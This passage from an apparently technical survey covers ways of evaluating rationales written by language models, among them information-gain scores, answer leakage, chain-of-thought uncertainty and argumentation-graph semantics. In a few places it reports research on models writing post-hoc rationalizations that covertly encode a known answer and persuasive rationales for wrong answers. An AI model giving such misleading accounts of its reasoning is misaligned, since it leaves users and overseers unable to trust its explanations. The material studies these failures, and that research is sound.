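Only RORA passes. If the scores use natural logarithms, as is usual, 0.673 is close to the maximum of 0.693 for a true-or-false question that starts at even odds. On ECQA, where the answers are not just "true" and "false", REV also ranked the leaking texts last. For individual StrategyQA rationales written by language models, RORA's correlation with human ratings was 0.36 and REV's was 0.05, so even RORA is a weak guide to a single text. RORA also depends on the assumption in its first step. If false answers in a dataset usually come with explanations that contain "cannot", the small model may flag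 that word even where it is part of the reason.

### Newer approaches

LAS, REV and RORA all require specially trained evaluators. Later work often reads the probabilities from the model that wrote the rationale. *STEP* (2026) cuts a reasoning trace after each step, appends a short prompt for the answer, and records the probability of each option. Other researchers ask a large model for a rating. In *Are Rationales Necessary and Sufficient?* (2026), a paper on misinformation, Qwen3-235B-A22B rates from 1 to 5 how misleading a rationale is, given the true label, and how much new knowledge it adds to the claim. These ratings are close to the two things REV combines in one number, but a prompted model's rating has no definition that we could check.

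Some methods now use the log ratio as a training signal. *LegalΔ* (2025) rewards a model for legal reasoning that makes the answer more probable. *RLP* (2025) rewards a model for writing a short thought that makes the next word of a text more predictable. The model writes the thought before it sees that word, which avoids the simplest kind of leakage.

When the model does see the answer first, a large gain in the answer's log probability is a reason for suspicion. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies reasoning that a model writes to fit a given response. One of its scores divides the gain by the largest possible gain, so a one-word answer that goes from a probability of 0.25 to 0.80 would score 1.68/2, or 0.84. Chen and colleagues would count a large gain in the rationale's favour, but Peng and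 colleagues treat an unusually high score as a sign that the text simply encodes the answer. The score alone cannot show which interpretation is right, because a sound derivation and a leak both make the answer easy to predict.

They also found that telling the model not to reveal the answer reduced the number of answer words in its reasoning but increased the visible answer's influence on which words it chose. They attribute this to a model having to keep track of an answer to avoid it. The result counts against any remedy for leakage that looks only for telltale words, though the responses studied were long replies to chat queries, not labels. It worked better to have the model first outline what each step should do, such as "calculate the ratio", without giving the result.

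Such texts also make poor training material. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) counts how often a correct answer appears within the first fifth of the reasoning. Two models trained on reasoning whose writer had seen the answer gave a correct answer that early in 48.7 and 45.2 per cent of their solutions to mathematics problems. When the writer had not seen the answer, the figures were 36.5 and 35.8 per cent.

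### Support for the wrong answer

Even with leakage removed, a rationale can support a wrong answer. Suppose a patient's correct treatment is option A, but a model chooses B and gives a rationale that raises the probability of B from 0.25 to 0.80 and lowers that of A from 0.25 to 0.10. The rationale gives the predicted answer 1.68 bits of support and the true answer −1.32 bits. Both figures are correct, so evaluators have to state which one they are reporting.

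REV measures how strongly a rationale supports the predicted answer. Chen and colleagues applied it to the reasoning of two early language models. The average score was 0.92 for GPT-3 and 0.99 for LaMDA, although GPT-3 had answered 77 per cent of the questions correctly and LaMDA only 59 per cent. Within each model, the rationales supported the chosen answer about as strongly when it was wrong as when it was right.

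A rationale can mislead even if its statements are true. *Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) measures how each step of a medical rationale changes the probability of the true answer. In one case, all the medical knowledge in the rationale is correct, but the model overlooks a more appropriate treatment and gets the answer wrong.

A model's growing confidence also does not show that its reasoning supports the true answer. Entropy measures how uncertain a model is across all the answers. If two answers each have a probability of 0.5, the entropy is 1 bit. A step that moves them to 0.9 and 0.1 reduces the entropy to 0.47 bits, whichever answer becomes more likely. But the true answer's log probability rises by 0.85 bits if it gets the 0.9 and falls by 2.32 bits if it gets the 0.1. Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026), in *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, prove that falling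 entropy does not by itself imply any average gain for the true answer. They tested sixteen open models on four benchmarks. In models with only the initial stage of training, falling entropy did not reliably accompany gains for the true answer. Later training generally strengthened the link, but it could weaken again on problems that were too hard for the model.

For a new claim, we don't know which verdict is true, so we can only calculate support for the predicted one, and a persuasive error inflates that figure. People face the same difficulty. Kim and colleagues found that explanations make people rely more on both right and wrong answers. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) compares several kinds of explanation for people who cannot check the solutions. Only a "dual explanation", which presents both sides, helped them tell correct answers from incorrect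 ones.

### Inference to the best explanation

Inference to the best explanation, which the philosopher Gilbert Harman popularised in 1965, also involves comparing both sides. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) describes it as considering several hypotheses and accepting the one that, if true, would best explain the evidence, judged by criteria such as simplicity, scope and fit with what we already know. By this standard, a rationale for one verdict has to be better than the rationales for rival verdicts, and we do not need to know how probable the verdict was beforehand.

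Dalal, Valentino and colleagues (2024), in *Inference to the Best Explanation in Large Language Models*, turned this into a program called IBE-Eval. It works on questions that ask which of two options is the likelier cause or effect of an event. Suppose a turbine has stopped, and the options are that the wind dropped or that someone painted the turbine. A language model explains each option in "if … then" steps:

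- If the wind drops, the turbine stops.
- If someone painted the turbine, workers climbed the tower. If workers climb the tower, the operator stops the turbine.

The program then scores each explanation on four criteria. Consistency here means validity. GPT-3.5 translates the text into Prolog, a logic programming language, and a solver looks for a proof. Parsimony has two measures, the number of rules in the proof and the number of nouns that do not occur in the question or option. The wind explanation needs one rule and no new nouns, while the paint explanation needs two rules and adds "workers", "tower" and "operator". Coherence here means the average strength with which each "if" part entails its "then" part, according to an NLI model. Uncertainty measures hedging words such as "probably". A linear regression fitted on a small set of examples combines the scores, and the program picks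 the option with the higher total.

Dalal and colleagues tested it on explanations that three old models, GPT-3.5 and two versions of Llama 2, wrote for questions from two datasets. The table gives the percentage of correct choices as a range across the three models, where guessing would give 50%.

| Basis for the choice | COPA | E-CARE |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 51–55 | 54 |
| Parsimony: rules in the proof | 53–67 | 54–66 |
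| Parsimony: new nouns | 58–67 | 57–66 |
| Coherence | 56–66 | 56–59 |
| Uncertainty | 61–70 | 56–60 |
| All criteria together | 70–77 | 70–74 |
| GPT-3.5 as judge | 47–63 | 43–61 |
| People | 91–100 | 90–92 |

Validity is barely better than guessing at identifying the correct option, because the models could construct a valid argument for either one. Parsimony works better because the models added premises to defend the wrong option. Proofs for wrong options used about 6 per cent more rules and introduced about 10 per cent more new concepts. The combined score had a rank correlation of 0.64 with human judgement, compared with 0.31 for the GPT-3.5 judge, though the human judges were the researchers themselves.

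The program never checks whether the premises are true, and averaging over the steps can hide a weak step in a long explanation. Hedging is also an unreliable criterion, because deleting "probably" from a bad explanation raises its score without improving its reasons, and a doctor who honestly says that the evidence is uncertain loses points. Choosing the better of two explanations is not very informative if both are poor, which can happen when the real cause is not among the options.

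A more general objection is that an explanation can be what the philosopher Peter Lipton called "lovely" (simple, elegant and unifying) without being "likely" (probably true). *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) argues that training on human preferences pushes language models towards loveliness. IBE-Eval's results suggest that loveliness was still some evidence of truth in these models' explanations. That could change if developers trained a model to score well on the same criteria, since it would learn to write parsimonious, confident explanations for wrong answers too.

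### Uncertainty in long chains

A rationale with many steps can be doubtful even when each step is probably right. If each of ten steps has a 95 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all ten are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. If the steps are not independent, that chance can be anywhere from 50 per cent, if no two steps fail together, to 95 per cent, if they all fail together. Steps that rely on the same source, for example, tend to fail together.

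Multiplying the probabilities of the steps does not give the probability that the conclusion is true, because it ignores which steps the conclusion depends on. A chain with a bad step can still end in the right answer. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* cites a benchmark of olympiad-level mathematics in which the share of invalid traces with correct answers reached 51.8 per cent.

ARES, the method from *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025), accounts for uncertainty in earlier steps when it scores later ones. Suppose a rationale starts from the fact that a turbine stood idle and continues, "So it was broken. So it needed repair." A language model gives the first inference a probability of 0.5, and the second a probability of 1 if the turbine was broken and 0 otherwise. A checker that assumes all the earlier text is true gives the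 last step a score of 1. ARES instead goes through the chain many times, each time keeping a step as a premise for later ones with a probability equal to that step's own score. "It was broken" is left out of about half the runs, so the score for "it needed repair" averages about 0.5.

ARES gives the same 60 per cent as multiplication if each of ten steps relies entirely on the one before. But if the tenth step relies only on the starting premises, its score stays at 95 per cent regardless of the steps in between.

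You et al. prove that, for *m* steps, *N* ≥ ln(2*m*/δ)/(2ε²) runs keep every estimated score within ε of its exact value with probability at least 1 − δ. For ten steps and ε = δ = 0.1, that is 265 runs. The exact value here is the average that the entailment model would produce over endless runs, so the guarantee covers sampling error but not the model's own mistakes. If the model confidently accepts a fallacy, the score will be precise but wrong. The method also takes the truth of the starting premises, or their probabilities, as given.

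With GPT-4o-mini, an old model, as the entailment model, ARES did best on artificial proofs from which the researchers had removed a rule. Its F1 score for separating sound steps from unsound ones was 0.90, while the next best method reached 0.63. ARES still scored at least 0.89 on chains of up to 50 steps. The advantage disappeared on two benchmarks of more natural reasoning. ARES scored 0.640 on one, against 0.643 for a model that judged the whole chain at once, and 0.708 on the other, against 0.699 for a checker that trusted all the earlier steps. You et al. point out that errors in those benchmarks spread less, and that annotators did not always mark the steps that inherited them.

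Any such calculation needs calibrated step probabilities, and a model's confidence may become less reliable as its reasoning goes on. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) reports that the average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.186 at the first step position to 0.312 at the eighth, although the trend was not statistically significant in a test on the eight positions. The study also measured accuracy at every position by whether the final answer was correct, not whether the step itself was.

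Another approach is to keep only the part of a chain that seems reliable enough. In an experiment in *Conformalized Safe Feasible Sets in Uncertain Decision Systems* (2026), a language model divides a response into claims, records which claims depend on which, and estimates its confidence in each. The method then selects a subset that includes every claim its members depend on. For example, if "it needed repair" depends on "it was broken", removing the second claim means removing the first as well.

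## Attack, support and acceptability in argument graphs

An objection can defeat an argument for a verdict, and a reply to the objection can restore it. An evaluator therefore needs a rule for deciding which arguments to accept in a rationale that contains objections and replies. The most influential rules come from Dung's (1995) *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, and Kotonya and Toni base one of their properties on them.

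### Working out which arguments survive

Dung's theory ignores what arguments are about and how they are built. An argumentation framework is just a set of arguments and an attack relation between them. Suppose the claim is that turbine 7 has repaid the energy used to build it, the verdict is "true", and the rationale contains three arguments:

- A: An accurate meter shows that turbine 7 has generated more energy than it took to build, so the claim is true.
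- B: Turbine 7's meter failed its last inspection, so it is not accurate.
- C: The meter that failed belongs to turbine 8, so turbine 7's meter did not fail.

B contradicts a premise of A, and C contradicts a premise of B, so the attacks form the chain C → B → A.

A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks itself or another member. The set defends an argument if it attacks every attacker of that argument. It is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its members. In the turbine example, five of the eight possible sets are conflict-free: the empty set, {A}, {B}, {C} and {A, C}. {A} is not admissible because it does not attack B, and {B} is not admissible because it does not attack C. The other three are admissible.

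A preferred extension is an admissible set that is not part of a larger admissible set. Here the only one is {A, C}. To find the grounded extension of a finite framework, we start with the arguments that nothing attacks, add every argument the set defends, and repeat until nothing changes. The first round gives {C}. C defends A by attacking B, so the second round gives {A, C}, and a third round adds nothing. Both extensions include the argument for the verdict.

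Grounded and preferred extensions differ when two arguments attack each other. In a well-known example, one argument concludes that Richard Nixon was a pacifist because he was a Quaker, and the other that he was not because he was a Republican. Each argument can defend itself by attacking the other, so there are two preferred extensions, with one argument in each. The grounded extension is empty because it has to start from an unattacked argument, and both arguments are attacked. Dung calls the preferred extensions credulous and the grounded extension sceptical.

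### What a support does

Dung's frameworks contain only attacks. Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex (2013), in *Bipolarity in argumentation graphs*, study bipolar frameworks, which add a support relation and are the model for Kotonya and Toni's argumentative explanations. But "support" can mean several things, and they compare three proposals:

- Deductive support: if *a* supports *b*, anyone who accepts *a* must accept *b*.
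- Necessary support: if *a* supports *b*, nobody can accept *b* without accepting *a*.
- Evidential support: some arguments stand by themselves, and every other argument needs support that comes from one of these.

How support is interpreted determines how far an attack spreads. In an example from Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex, lighting a lamp requires a working electric meter, and an electrician has found a fault in the meter. The support is necessary, so the fault also counts against the lamp lighting. They call this a secondary attack.

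In another example, Liverpool will win the football league if it wins its last match or if Manchester fails to win its own. An injury to Liverpool's best player attacks the claim that Liverpool will win the match. This should not create a secondary attack on the claim that Liverpool will win the league, because Manchester may still fail to win. The support here is deductive, so attacks spread from the supported argument back to the supporting one. If Liverpool did not win the league, it cannot have won its last match.

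Neither the necessary nor the deductive reading of support suits Kotonya and Toni's Definition 4. In the King example, *a*₁ (the USA has no king) and *a*₂ (the White House is the President's residence) support each other because they share a conclusion. Suppose someone attacks *a*₂ by arguing that the President has moved out. With necessary support, the attack spreads to the argument that *a*₂ supports. With deductive support, it spreads to the argument that supports *a*₂. Both are *a*₁, so on either reading the President's move would count against the argument that the USA has no king, even though it is irrelevant to that argument.

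Müller, Vesic and Yun (2026), in *Rejecting Arguments Based on Doubt in Structured Bipolar Argumentation*, avoid this by looking at the sentences inside the arguments. In their definition, a set of arguments supports another argument if the set's sentences include all of that argument's premises. Someone who accepts the set must also accept that argument unless she has a reason to reject the inference. Two arguments that share only a conclusion do not support each other. An argument that supplies only one of two premises is not a support by itself, because the other premise could still be false.

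### The rule against cycles

Definition 10 extends non-circularity to argumentative explanations. An explanation is dialectically non-circular if no chain of attacks, supports or both leads from an argument back to itself. The turbine rationale meets this condition, but Kotonya and Toni's fuller graph of the King example does not, because *a*₁ and *a*₂ support each other.

This failure is hard to avoid. Accrual and rebutting usually run in both directions, so two arguments for the same verdict form a cycle, as do an argument for the verdict and one against it. Even a single argument forms a cycle, because Definition 4 does not require the two arguments to be different and every argument therefore supports itself by accrual.

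The rule also excludes the rebuttals with which Kotonya and Toni wanted to set evidence for the prediction against evidence for a rival verdict.

We could satisfy Definition 10 by deleting one of the two arrows, but that would decide the dispute in a way the evidence doesn't justify. If only the Quaker argument attacks the Republican one, the grounded extension contains the Quaker argument, and we conclude that Nixon was a pacifist. Müller and colleagues give a case closer to fact-checking, in which Clara says that Anne-Sophie owns a certain violin and Diego says that Hilary does. A graph of this evidence should contain a cycle, because the witnesses contradict each other.

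Dung's semantics can handle cycles, and his first example contains one. Two people whose countries are at war argue about who is blocking negotiations. The first says that talks are impossible because her government does not recognise his. She replies that his government does not recognise hers either. These two arguments attack each other, which creates the cycle. He then says that her government is a terrorist government, which is meant to justify withholding recognition and so attacks her reply. Nothing attacks this third argument, so it enters the grounded extension. Because it defeats her reply, his opening argument enters in the next round.

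Some attack cycles cannot be resolved. Dung describes three people who may marry one another, where the first loves the second, the second loves the third, and the third loves the first. Whichever two marry, one of them would rather be with the person left out, who would prefer that too. If each possible marriage is an argument, the three arguments attack one another in a cycle, and no admissible set contains any of them. Dung attributes the problem to the situation being represented, not to the framework.

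A rule against cycles of attacks still has some merit. Dung proves that if no chain of attacks is infinite, which in a finite graph means that there are no cycles of attacks, the grounded extension is also the only preferred extension. Credulous and sceptical readers then accept the same arguments. This makes such graphs easier to evaluate, but a rationale about conflicting evidence can be good even if its graph contains cycles.

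Cycles of support, unlike cycles of attack, do not affect which arguments Dung's semantics accepts. If a rationale infers a post's accuracy from its author's reliability, and her reliability from the post's accuracy, nothing attacks either argument, so the grounded extension contains both. Definition 10 rightly rejects this explanation, but it also rejects ordinary disagreements. It would avoid this if it applied only to supports in which one argument's conclusion implies another's premise, and not to attacks or accrual.

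Even that version is slightly too strict. If the author's record elsewhere also shows that she is reliable, the circle does no harm, because the argument about the post no longer depends on it. Under evidential support, both arguments are acceptable with this record but not without it, because without it neither traces back to an argument that stands by itself.

### Definition 12 and its repair

Kotonya and Toni's property of acceptability applies when arguments are either accepted or rejected. What it requires depends on the model's confidence in its prediction *ŷ*. For a prediction with top or high confidence, Definition 12 requires that "there exists no" set of arguments that contains every argument for *ŷ* and attacks every argument that attacks one of its members. The paper then explains this to mean that the set "defends itself against all attacking arguments", which is the opposite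 requirement.

Kotonya and Toni must have meant the gloss. The King graph contains no attacks, so the set {*a*₁, *a*₂} has nothing to defend itself against and meets the description. The explanation is therefore unacceptable under the formal wording, but they call it acceptable.

Removing the "no" is not enough, because the definition also omits Dung's condition that the set be conflict-free. Consider another rationale for the verdict that turbine 7 has repaid its energy:

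- X: Turbine 7 ran at full power from 2019 to 2021, so it has repaid its energy.
- Y: Its gearbox was broken throughout 2020, so it did not run at full power from 2019 to 2021.
- Z: It was dismantled in 2019, a month after it was built, so it had no gearbox in 2020 and never repaid its energy.

Y attacks X, Z attacks Y, and X and Z attack each other, so the set {X, Z} attacks every attacker of its members. Under the gloss, the verdict "true" therefore counts as well defended, even though Z, which defends it, is an argument that the verdict is false. No admissible set contains X, because X conflicts with both Y and Z and does not itself attack Y.

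For low confidence, the definition requires that a set containing every argument for *ŷ* have a member attacked by some argument outside the set that the set does not attack back. It does not specify whether this must hold for every such set or only for one. It cannot hold for every set, because no argument lies outside the set of all arguments. Requiring it for only one set is too weak. In the first turbine rationale, B attacks A and {A} does not attack B back, so the explanation would suit a low-confidence prediction even though C fully counters B.

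The smallest repair uses Dung's admissible sets. An explanation with at least one argument for *ŷ* is acceptable if:

- at top or high confidence, some admissible set contains every argument for *ŷ*;
- at low or bottom confidence, no admissible set does.

This version gives the right result for both turbine rationales, but not for evenly balanced evidence. The Quaker argument forms an admissible set by itself, so a model could be highly confident that Nixon was a pacifist and have an acceptable explanation, and another could use the same graph while being highly confident that he was not. A model that was unsure would have an unacceptable explanation, even though being unsure seems appropriate here.

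Requiring every argument for *ŷ* to survive is also too strict. If the President has moved out, *a*₂ is defeated, but *a*₁ still refutes the claim about the King. We can avoid both problems by using the grounded extension and requiring it to contain at least one argument for *ŷ* at high confidence and none at low confidence. An evaluator can list any defeated arguments separately.

Under grounded semantics, however, one poor objection can block a good argument. If an anonymous commenter claims that turbine 7 never produced as much energy as it took to build, that argument and the meter reading rebut each other, and the grounded extension contains neither. To prefer the meter reading, an evaluator has to give the arguments different strengths.

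Kotonya and Toni's example of a low-confidence prediction also shows why the meaning of support matters. In the example, *a*₁ supports *a*₂, *a*₂ supports the argument for the prediction, and *a*₃ attacks *a*₂. They call the explanation unacceptable because nothing attacks the argument for the prediction directly. If the support from *a*₂ is necessary, however, *a*₃ makes a secondary attack on that argument, which has no defence against it, so the explanation suits a low-confidence prediction. Kotonya and Toni mention extending the definition so that chains of support can provide a defence, but in this case the chain passes on an attack.

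### The metrics

Kotonya and Toni measure acceptability as follows:

Acc(**E**) = (1/*N*) Σ (1/|Atts(*a*ᵢ)|) Σ δ(*a*ⱼ)

The first sum runs over the arguments for *ŷ*, and the second over each argument's attackers *a*ⱼ. |Atts(*a*ᵢ)| is the number of attackers of *a*ᵢ, and *N* is the number of arguments in the whole explanation. The function δ is 1 if some argument attacks *a*ⱼ and 0 otherwise. An acceptable explanation should score 1 at high confidence.

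In the chain C → B → A, C attacks B, B attacks A, and only A argues for the verdict. A's only attacker is itself attacked, so the inner average is 1. Dividing by the three arguments gives a score of 1/3, even though {A, C} is admissible. A longer defence would lower the score further. If an argument for *ŷ* has no attackers, as in the King graph, the formula divides 0 by 0.

A score of 1 is almost impossible because every argument in the explanation, including the attackers, would have to be for *ŷ* and have an attacker. When confidence is low, Kotonya and Toni expect any score other than 1, so nearly every explanation with a defined score passes.

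We can fix both faults by dividing by the number of arguments for *ŷ* instead of *N* and counting each unattacked argument as 1. The turbine chain and the King graph then both score 1.

The corrected metric still covers only one step beyond each attacker. Suppose we add argument D: "Turbine 8 had no meter at the time, so the meter that failed was not turbine 8's." D attacks C, so C no longer successfully defends A against B. The grounded extension is now {B, D}, which excludes A. But the score remains 1 because C still attacks B. Kotonya and Toni avoid such cases by restricting the metrics to trees of depth at most two, which cannot include D.

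*GRASP* (Misra, Orvieto and colleagues, 2026), a paper on ranking arguments in debates, uses the same one-step test without that restriction. It calls an argument structurally sufficient if every argument that attacks it is itself attacked, even if by an argument that is defeated. A is therefore structurally sufficient even after D has defeated A's only defender. The ranking itself uses numerical scores, but the yes-or-no criterion can accept arguments that Dung's semantics rejects. Computing the grounded extension avoids this problem and is simple, since each round either adds an argument or ends the search.

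The circularity metric, CIR, averages over the arguments and checks for attacks or supports that begin and end at the same argument. As described, it detects self-attack and self-support but misses longer cycles. The King graph therefore gets the best possible score of 0 despite violating Definition 10. Kotonya and Toni define CIR only for trees, which have no cycles, so every such graph scores 0. An ordinary search for cycles would test Definition 10 directly.

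### Objections that the graph leaves out

With arguments A, B and C, the turbine rationale succeeds because C answers the problem with the inspection. If the writer leaves out C, the rationale fails. If she also leaves out B, the rationale succeeds again because nothing attacks A. Leaving out an objection therefore gives the same result as answering it, and a better result than admitting that there is no answer. A model that writes its own rationale can determine which objections appear in the graph.

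Misra and colleagues acknowledge this limit explicitly, contrasting structural sufficiency with global sufficiency, which requires an argument to withstand objections that one could anticipate, even if nobody has raised them. Rocha, Cozman and Villata (2026), in *Assessing the Minimal Dialectical Quality in Argumentation*, make a similar choice for essays. Their standard requires cogent arguments for the main points and effective replies to counterarguments "when these are present". An evaluator can apply it without outside knowledge, even to an essay she disagrees with. They found that it aligned well with people's ratings, but people who read only the essay may also miss what it leaves out.

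We can do better in fact-checking because the evidence is available. A basic test of completeness would find each statement in the evidence that contradicts the verdict or a premise of an argument for it. The graph should contain every such statement as an attack, whether or not it also contains a reply. The windmill rationale quotes the part about good wind sites but omits the part about poorly placed windmills, which may never generate as much energy as it took to build them. If the evidence includes the whole quotation, this test should flag the omission. The test cannot find objections that are missing from the evidence, and an NLI model would wrongly flag some statements as contradictions.

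Müller and colleagues instead let the reader reject an argument that nothing attacks. In their example, somebody argues that a violin is a Stradivarius because Alex says so. A reader may doubt that Alex said it, since Alex seems to know nothing about violins, but have no counterargument to add to the graph. The grounded extension still includes the argument. Their semantics allows her to leave it out unless she already accepts all its premises and has no reason to reject the inference. This is realistic, but it provides no criterion for which doubts are reasonable.

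### Critical questions

Argumentation schemes offer more guidance. In *Argumentation Schemes* (2008), Douglas Walton, Chris Reed and Fabrizio Macagno catalogued about sixty common patterns of defeasible argument, such as appeals to expert opinion, each with critical questions about how that pattern can fail. The six questions for expert opinion are whether the person is a credible expert, whether the claim is in her field, what exactly she asserted, whether she is trustworthy, whether other experts agree, and whether she has evidence.

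Asking such questions exposes some of the faults that a graph misses. In Pollock's example, Simon answers the first question when he says that the ornithologist Herbert is incompetent. An evaluator who knew the scheme would have asked that question without waiting for Simon. Asking "What exactly did she assert?" would have exposed the fault in the windmill text, which quoted the words "never generate" from a sentence denying that a professor had said them.

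*TRACE* (2026), a method for auditing the reasoning behind AI agents' decisions, scores this as the number of critical questions answered divided by the number that apply. If a rationale relies on an expert and answers two of the six questions, all of which apply, its coverage score is 1/3. The score penalises unanswered questions even when the graph contains no objection. But it depends on which scheme the evaluator assigns to the argument and which questions she considers applicable. A bad answer may also count as an answer. TRACE therefore uses the schemes only for screening and bases the verdict on further tests.

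Language models can write critical questions for a particular text. *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (2025) describes the winning entry in a competition to generate such questions. The researchers gave a model the schemes found in a text, with definitions and question templates, and asked for questions about the arguments. They then prompted a model to act as a sceptical judge and choose the best three, treating questions that came up several times as important.

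It makes more sense for an evaluator to treat an unanswered question as a reason for doubt, in Müller and colleagues' sense, than to add every such question to the graph as an attack. If every unanswered question counted as an attack, no appeal to an expert would survive, because one can always ask whether the expert is trustworthy, and then whether whoever vouches for her is. The evaluator should report the result conditionally, such as "accepted, provided that turbine 7's meter is accurate". If the evidence then shows that the meter is faulty, the evaluator adds that to the graph as an argument and recomputes the extension.

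The standard questions are also general and concern one argument at a time. If an expert says that turbine 7 has generated as much energy as was used to build and maintain it, the questions may prompt an evaluator to check the expert's qualifications and data. They are less likely to prompt the evaluator to ask whether the operator has replaced the blades, which would have increased the energy used.

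## Argument strength and the model's confidence

Dung's semantics treats all arguments as equally strong, so an anonymous comment can cancel out a meter reading. A quantitative bipolar argumentation framework avoids this by giving each argument a base score between 0 and 1 for its strength by itself. The framework is ⟨*A*, *R*⁻, *R*⁺, τ⟩, where *A* is a set of arguments, *R*⁻ contains the attacks, *R*⁺ contains the supports, and τ assigns the base scores. A rule called a gradual semantics then calculates each argument's final strength, also called its dialectical strength, from its base score and the final strengths of its attackers and supporters.

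### Calculating a strength

One widely used gradual semantics is DF-QuAD, short for "discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate". It first combines an argument's attackers into one number and its supporters into another. For arguments with strengths *v*₁, …, *v*ₙ, the combined strength is

*F* = 1 − (1 − *v*₁) × … × (1 − *v*ₙ),

or 0 if there are no such arguments. Two attackers at 0.5 therefore combine to 0.75. If *v*₀ is the base score, *v*ₐ the combined attack and *v*ₛ the combined support, the final strength is:

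- *v*₀ − *v*₀(*v*ₐ − *v*ₛ) if the attack is at least as strong as the support;
- *v*₀ + (1 − *v*₀)(*v*ₛ − *v*ₐ) if the support is stronger.

Suppose the claim that turbine 7 has generated at least as much energy as it took to build has a neutral base score of 0.5. A neighbour's report that the turbine rarely turned attacks the claim at 0.6. A meter reading supports it at 0.8, but the meter's failed inspection attacks the reading at 0.5.

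The calculation starts at the outer end of the tree, where the failed inspection reduces the strength of the meter reading to 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The attack on the claim (0.6) is now 0.2 stronger than the support (0.4), so the claim's strength falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4. If 0.5 is the threshold for "true", the verdict is "false".

If the inspection turns out to be a formality and its score drops to 0.1, the meter reading keeps a strength of 0.72. The support is then 0.12 stronger than the attack, and the claim's strength rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.56, so the verdict becomes "true".

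### Two principles and what they leave open

Researchers have proposed many conditions that a gradual semantics should meet. Baroni, Rago and Toni (2018), in *How Many Properties Do We Need for Gradual Argumentation?*, collected 29 of them, sorted them into 11 groups, and showed that two principles, in their strict or ordinary forms, imply them all:

- Balance: if an argument's attackers and supporters are equally strong, the argument keeps its base score. If the attackers are stronger, it does not end above its base score, and if the supporters are stronger, it does not end below it.
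- Monotonicity: a higher base score, stronger supporters or weaker attackers never make an argument weaker.

Semantics that satisfy these principles can still give different verdicts. Another semantics, quadratic energy, adds the supporters' strengths and subtracts the attackers' strengths to get an energy *E*. The final strength is τ + (1 − τ)*h*(*E*) − τ*h*(−*E*), where *h*(*x*) = *x*²/(1 + *x*²) for positive *x* and 0 otherwise. According to *Argumentation for Common Ground* (2026), both semantics satisfy balance and monotonicity.

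In the original turbine tree, quadratic energy reduces the meter reading's strength only to 0.64, just above the neighbour's 0.6. The claim ends at 0.501 and counts as true, whereas it ended at 0.4 under DF-QuAD. Balance requires that the failed inspection not strengthen the meter reading, but it does not determine how much strength the reading loses.

The gap can be wider. If a claim at 0.5 has one attacker at 0.9 and three supporters at 0.5, DF-QuAD gives 0.49 and quadratic energy gives 0.63. Balance does not apply here, because neither group is at least as strong as the other. Baroni and colleagues count one group as at least as strong as a second if each member of the second can be matched with a different member of the first that is at least as strong. No supporter is as strong as the attacker, and one attacker cannot be matched with three supporters.

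Whether three moderate reasons should outweigh one strong objection depends on whether the reasons are independent. If all three come from the same press release, adding them up counts that source three times. Neither formula accounts for this, so an evaluator should first merge arguments that share a source, then report whether the verdict changes under a different semantics.

It is also unclear what a strength of 0.4 means. Prakken (2021) distinguishes logical, dialectical and rhetorical aspects of argument strength and insists that anyone who proposes a gradual semantics should state which one it models. An argument can be strong in one aspect and weak in another. For example, the strengths that Misra and colleagues calculate from debate graphs do not correlate with people's judgements of how convincing the arguments are.

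### Dialectical faithfulness

Kotonya and Toni use dialectical strength to compare an explanation with the model's confidence in its prediction *ŷ*. Under Definition 11, an argumentative explanation is dialectically faithful if it meets the condition for the relevant level of confidence:

- Top confidence: no argument rebuts any argument for *ŷ*.
- High confidence: the arguments for *ŷ* are stronger than the arguments that attack them.
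- Low confidence: the arguments for *ŷ* are all weak, or some argument that rebuts one of them is stronger than they are.

The definition leaves "weak" and the boundaries between the levels open, and it has no condition for middling confidence.

The condition for top confidence is in one way looser than the condition for high confidence, because it excludes only rebuttals, which are attacks that contradict the conclusion. Suppose the only argument for the verdict is the meter reading, with an initial strength of 0.8, and the failed inspection attacks its premise with a strength of 0.9. DF-QuAD reduces the meter argument's strength to 0.08. The explanation fails the high-confidence condition because the attacker is stronger, but it passes the top-confidence condition because nothing rebuts the meter argument. Requiring explanations at top confidence to also meet the high-confidence condition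 would remove this inconsistency.

The condition for top confidence is too strict in one respect, because a single absurd rebuttal violates it even if the explanation completely refutes that rebuttal. For very confident predictions, the condition therefore favors rationales that omit objections over those that answer them.

Acceptability (Definition 12) is the yes-or-no counterpart of dialectical faithfulness, but an explanation can be dialectically faithful without being acceptable. In Kotonya and Toni's low-confidence example, *a*₁ supports *a*₂, which supports *a*₄, the only argument for *ŷ*. Another argument, *a*₃, attacks *a*₂. Kotonya and Toni call this explanation unacceptable, but they also call it dialectically faithful because the attack makes *a*₂ weak.

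A weak *a*₂ is not enough to make the explanation dialectically faithful, because Definition 11 requires *a*₄ to be weak. *a*₄ has a supporter and no attackers, so its final strength cannot be below its base score under any balanced semantics. If all four base scores are 0.5, the attack and support on *a*₂ cancel out, and DF-QuAD raises *a*₄ to 0.75. That is hardly weak, so the explanation does not suit low confidence under either definition.

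The explanation is dialectically faithful only if *a*₄ has a low base score. With base scores of 0.2 for *a*₁ and *a*₄, 0.5 for *a*₂ and 0.9 for *a*₃, *a*₂ falls to 0.15 and *a*₄ rises to 0.32. The disagreement with acceptability is then real, because a numerical score can represent an argument that is poor in itself, while Dung's semantics accepts every argument that nothing attacks.

### Whose confidence?

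Definition 11 assumes that a model has one level of confidence, but different ways of measuring it can give different verdicts. In *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5-turbo, now an old model, on 500 medical claims. When it had to answer "true" or "false", it was right about 67 per cent of the time. When it instead gave a confidence from 0 to 100, with anything above 50 counted as "true", it was right only 57 per cent of the time, so the two methods must have given different verdicts on at least about a tenth of the claims.

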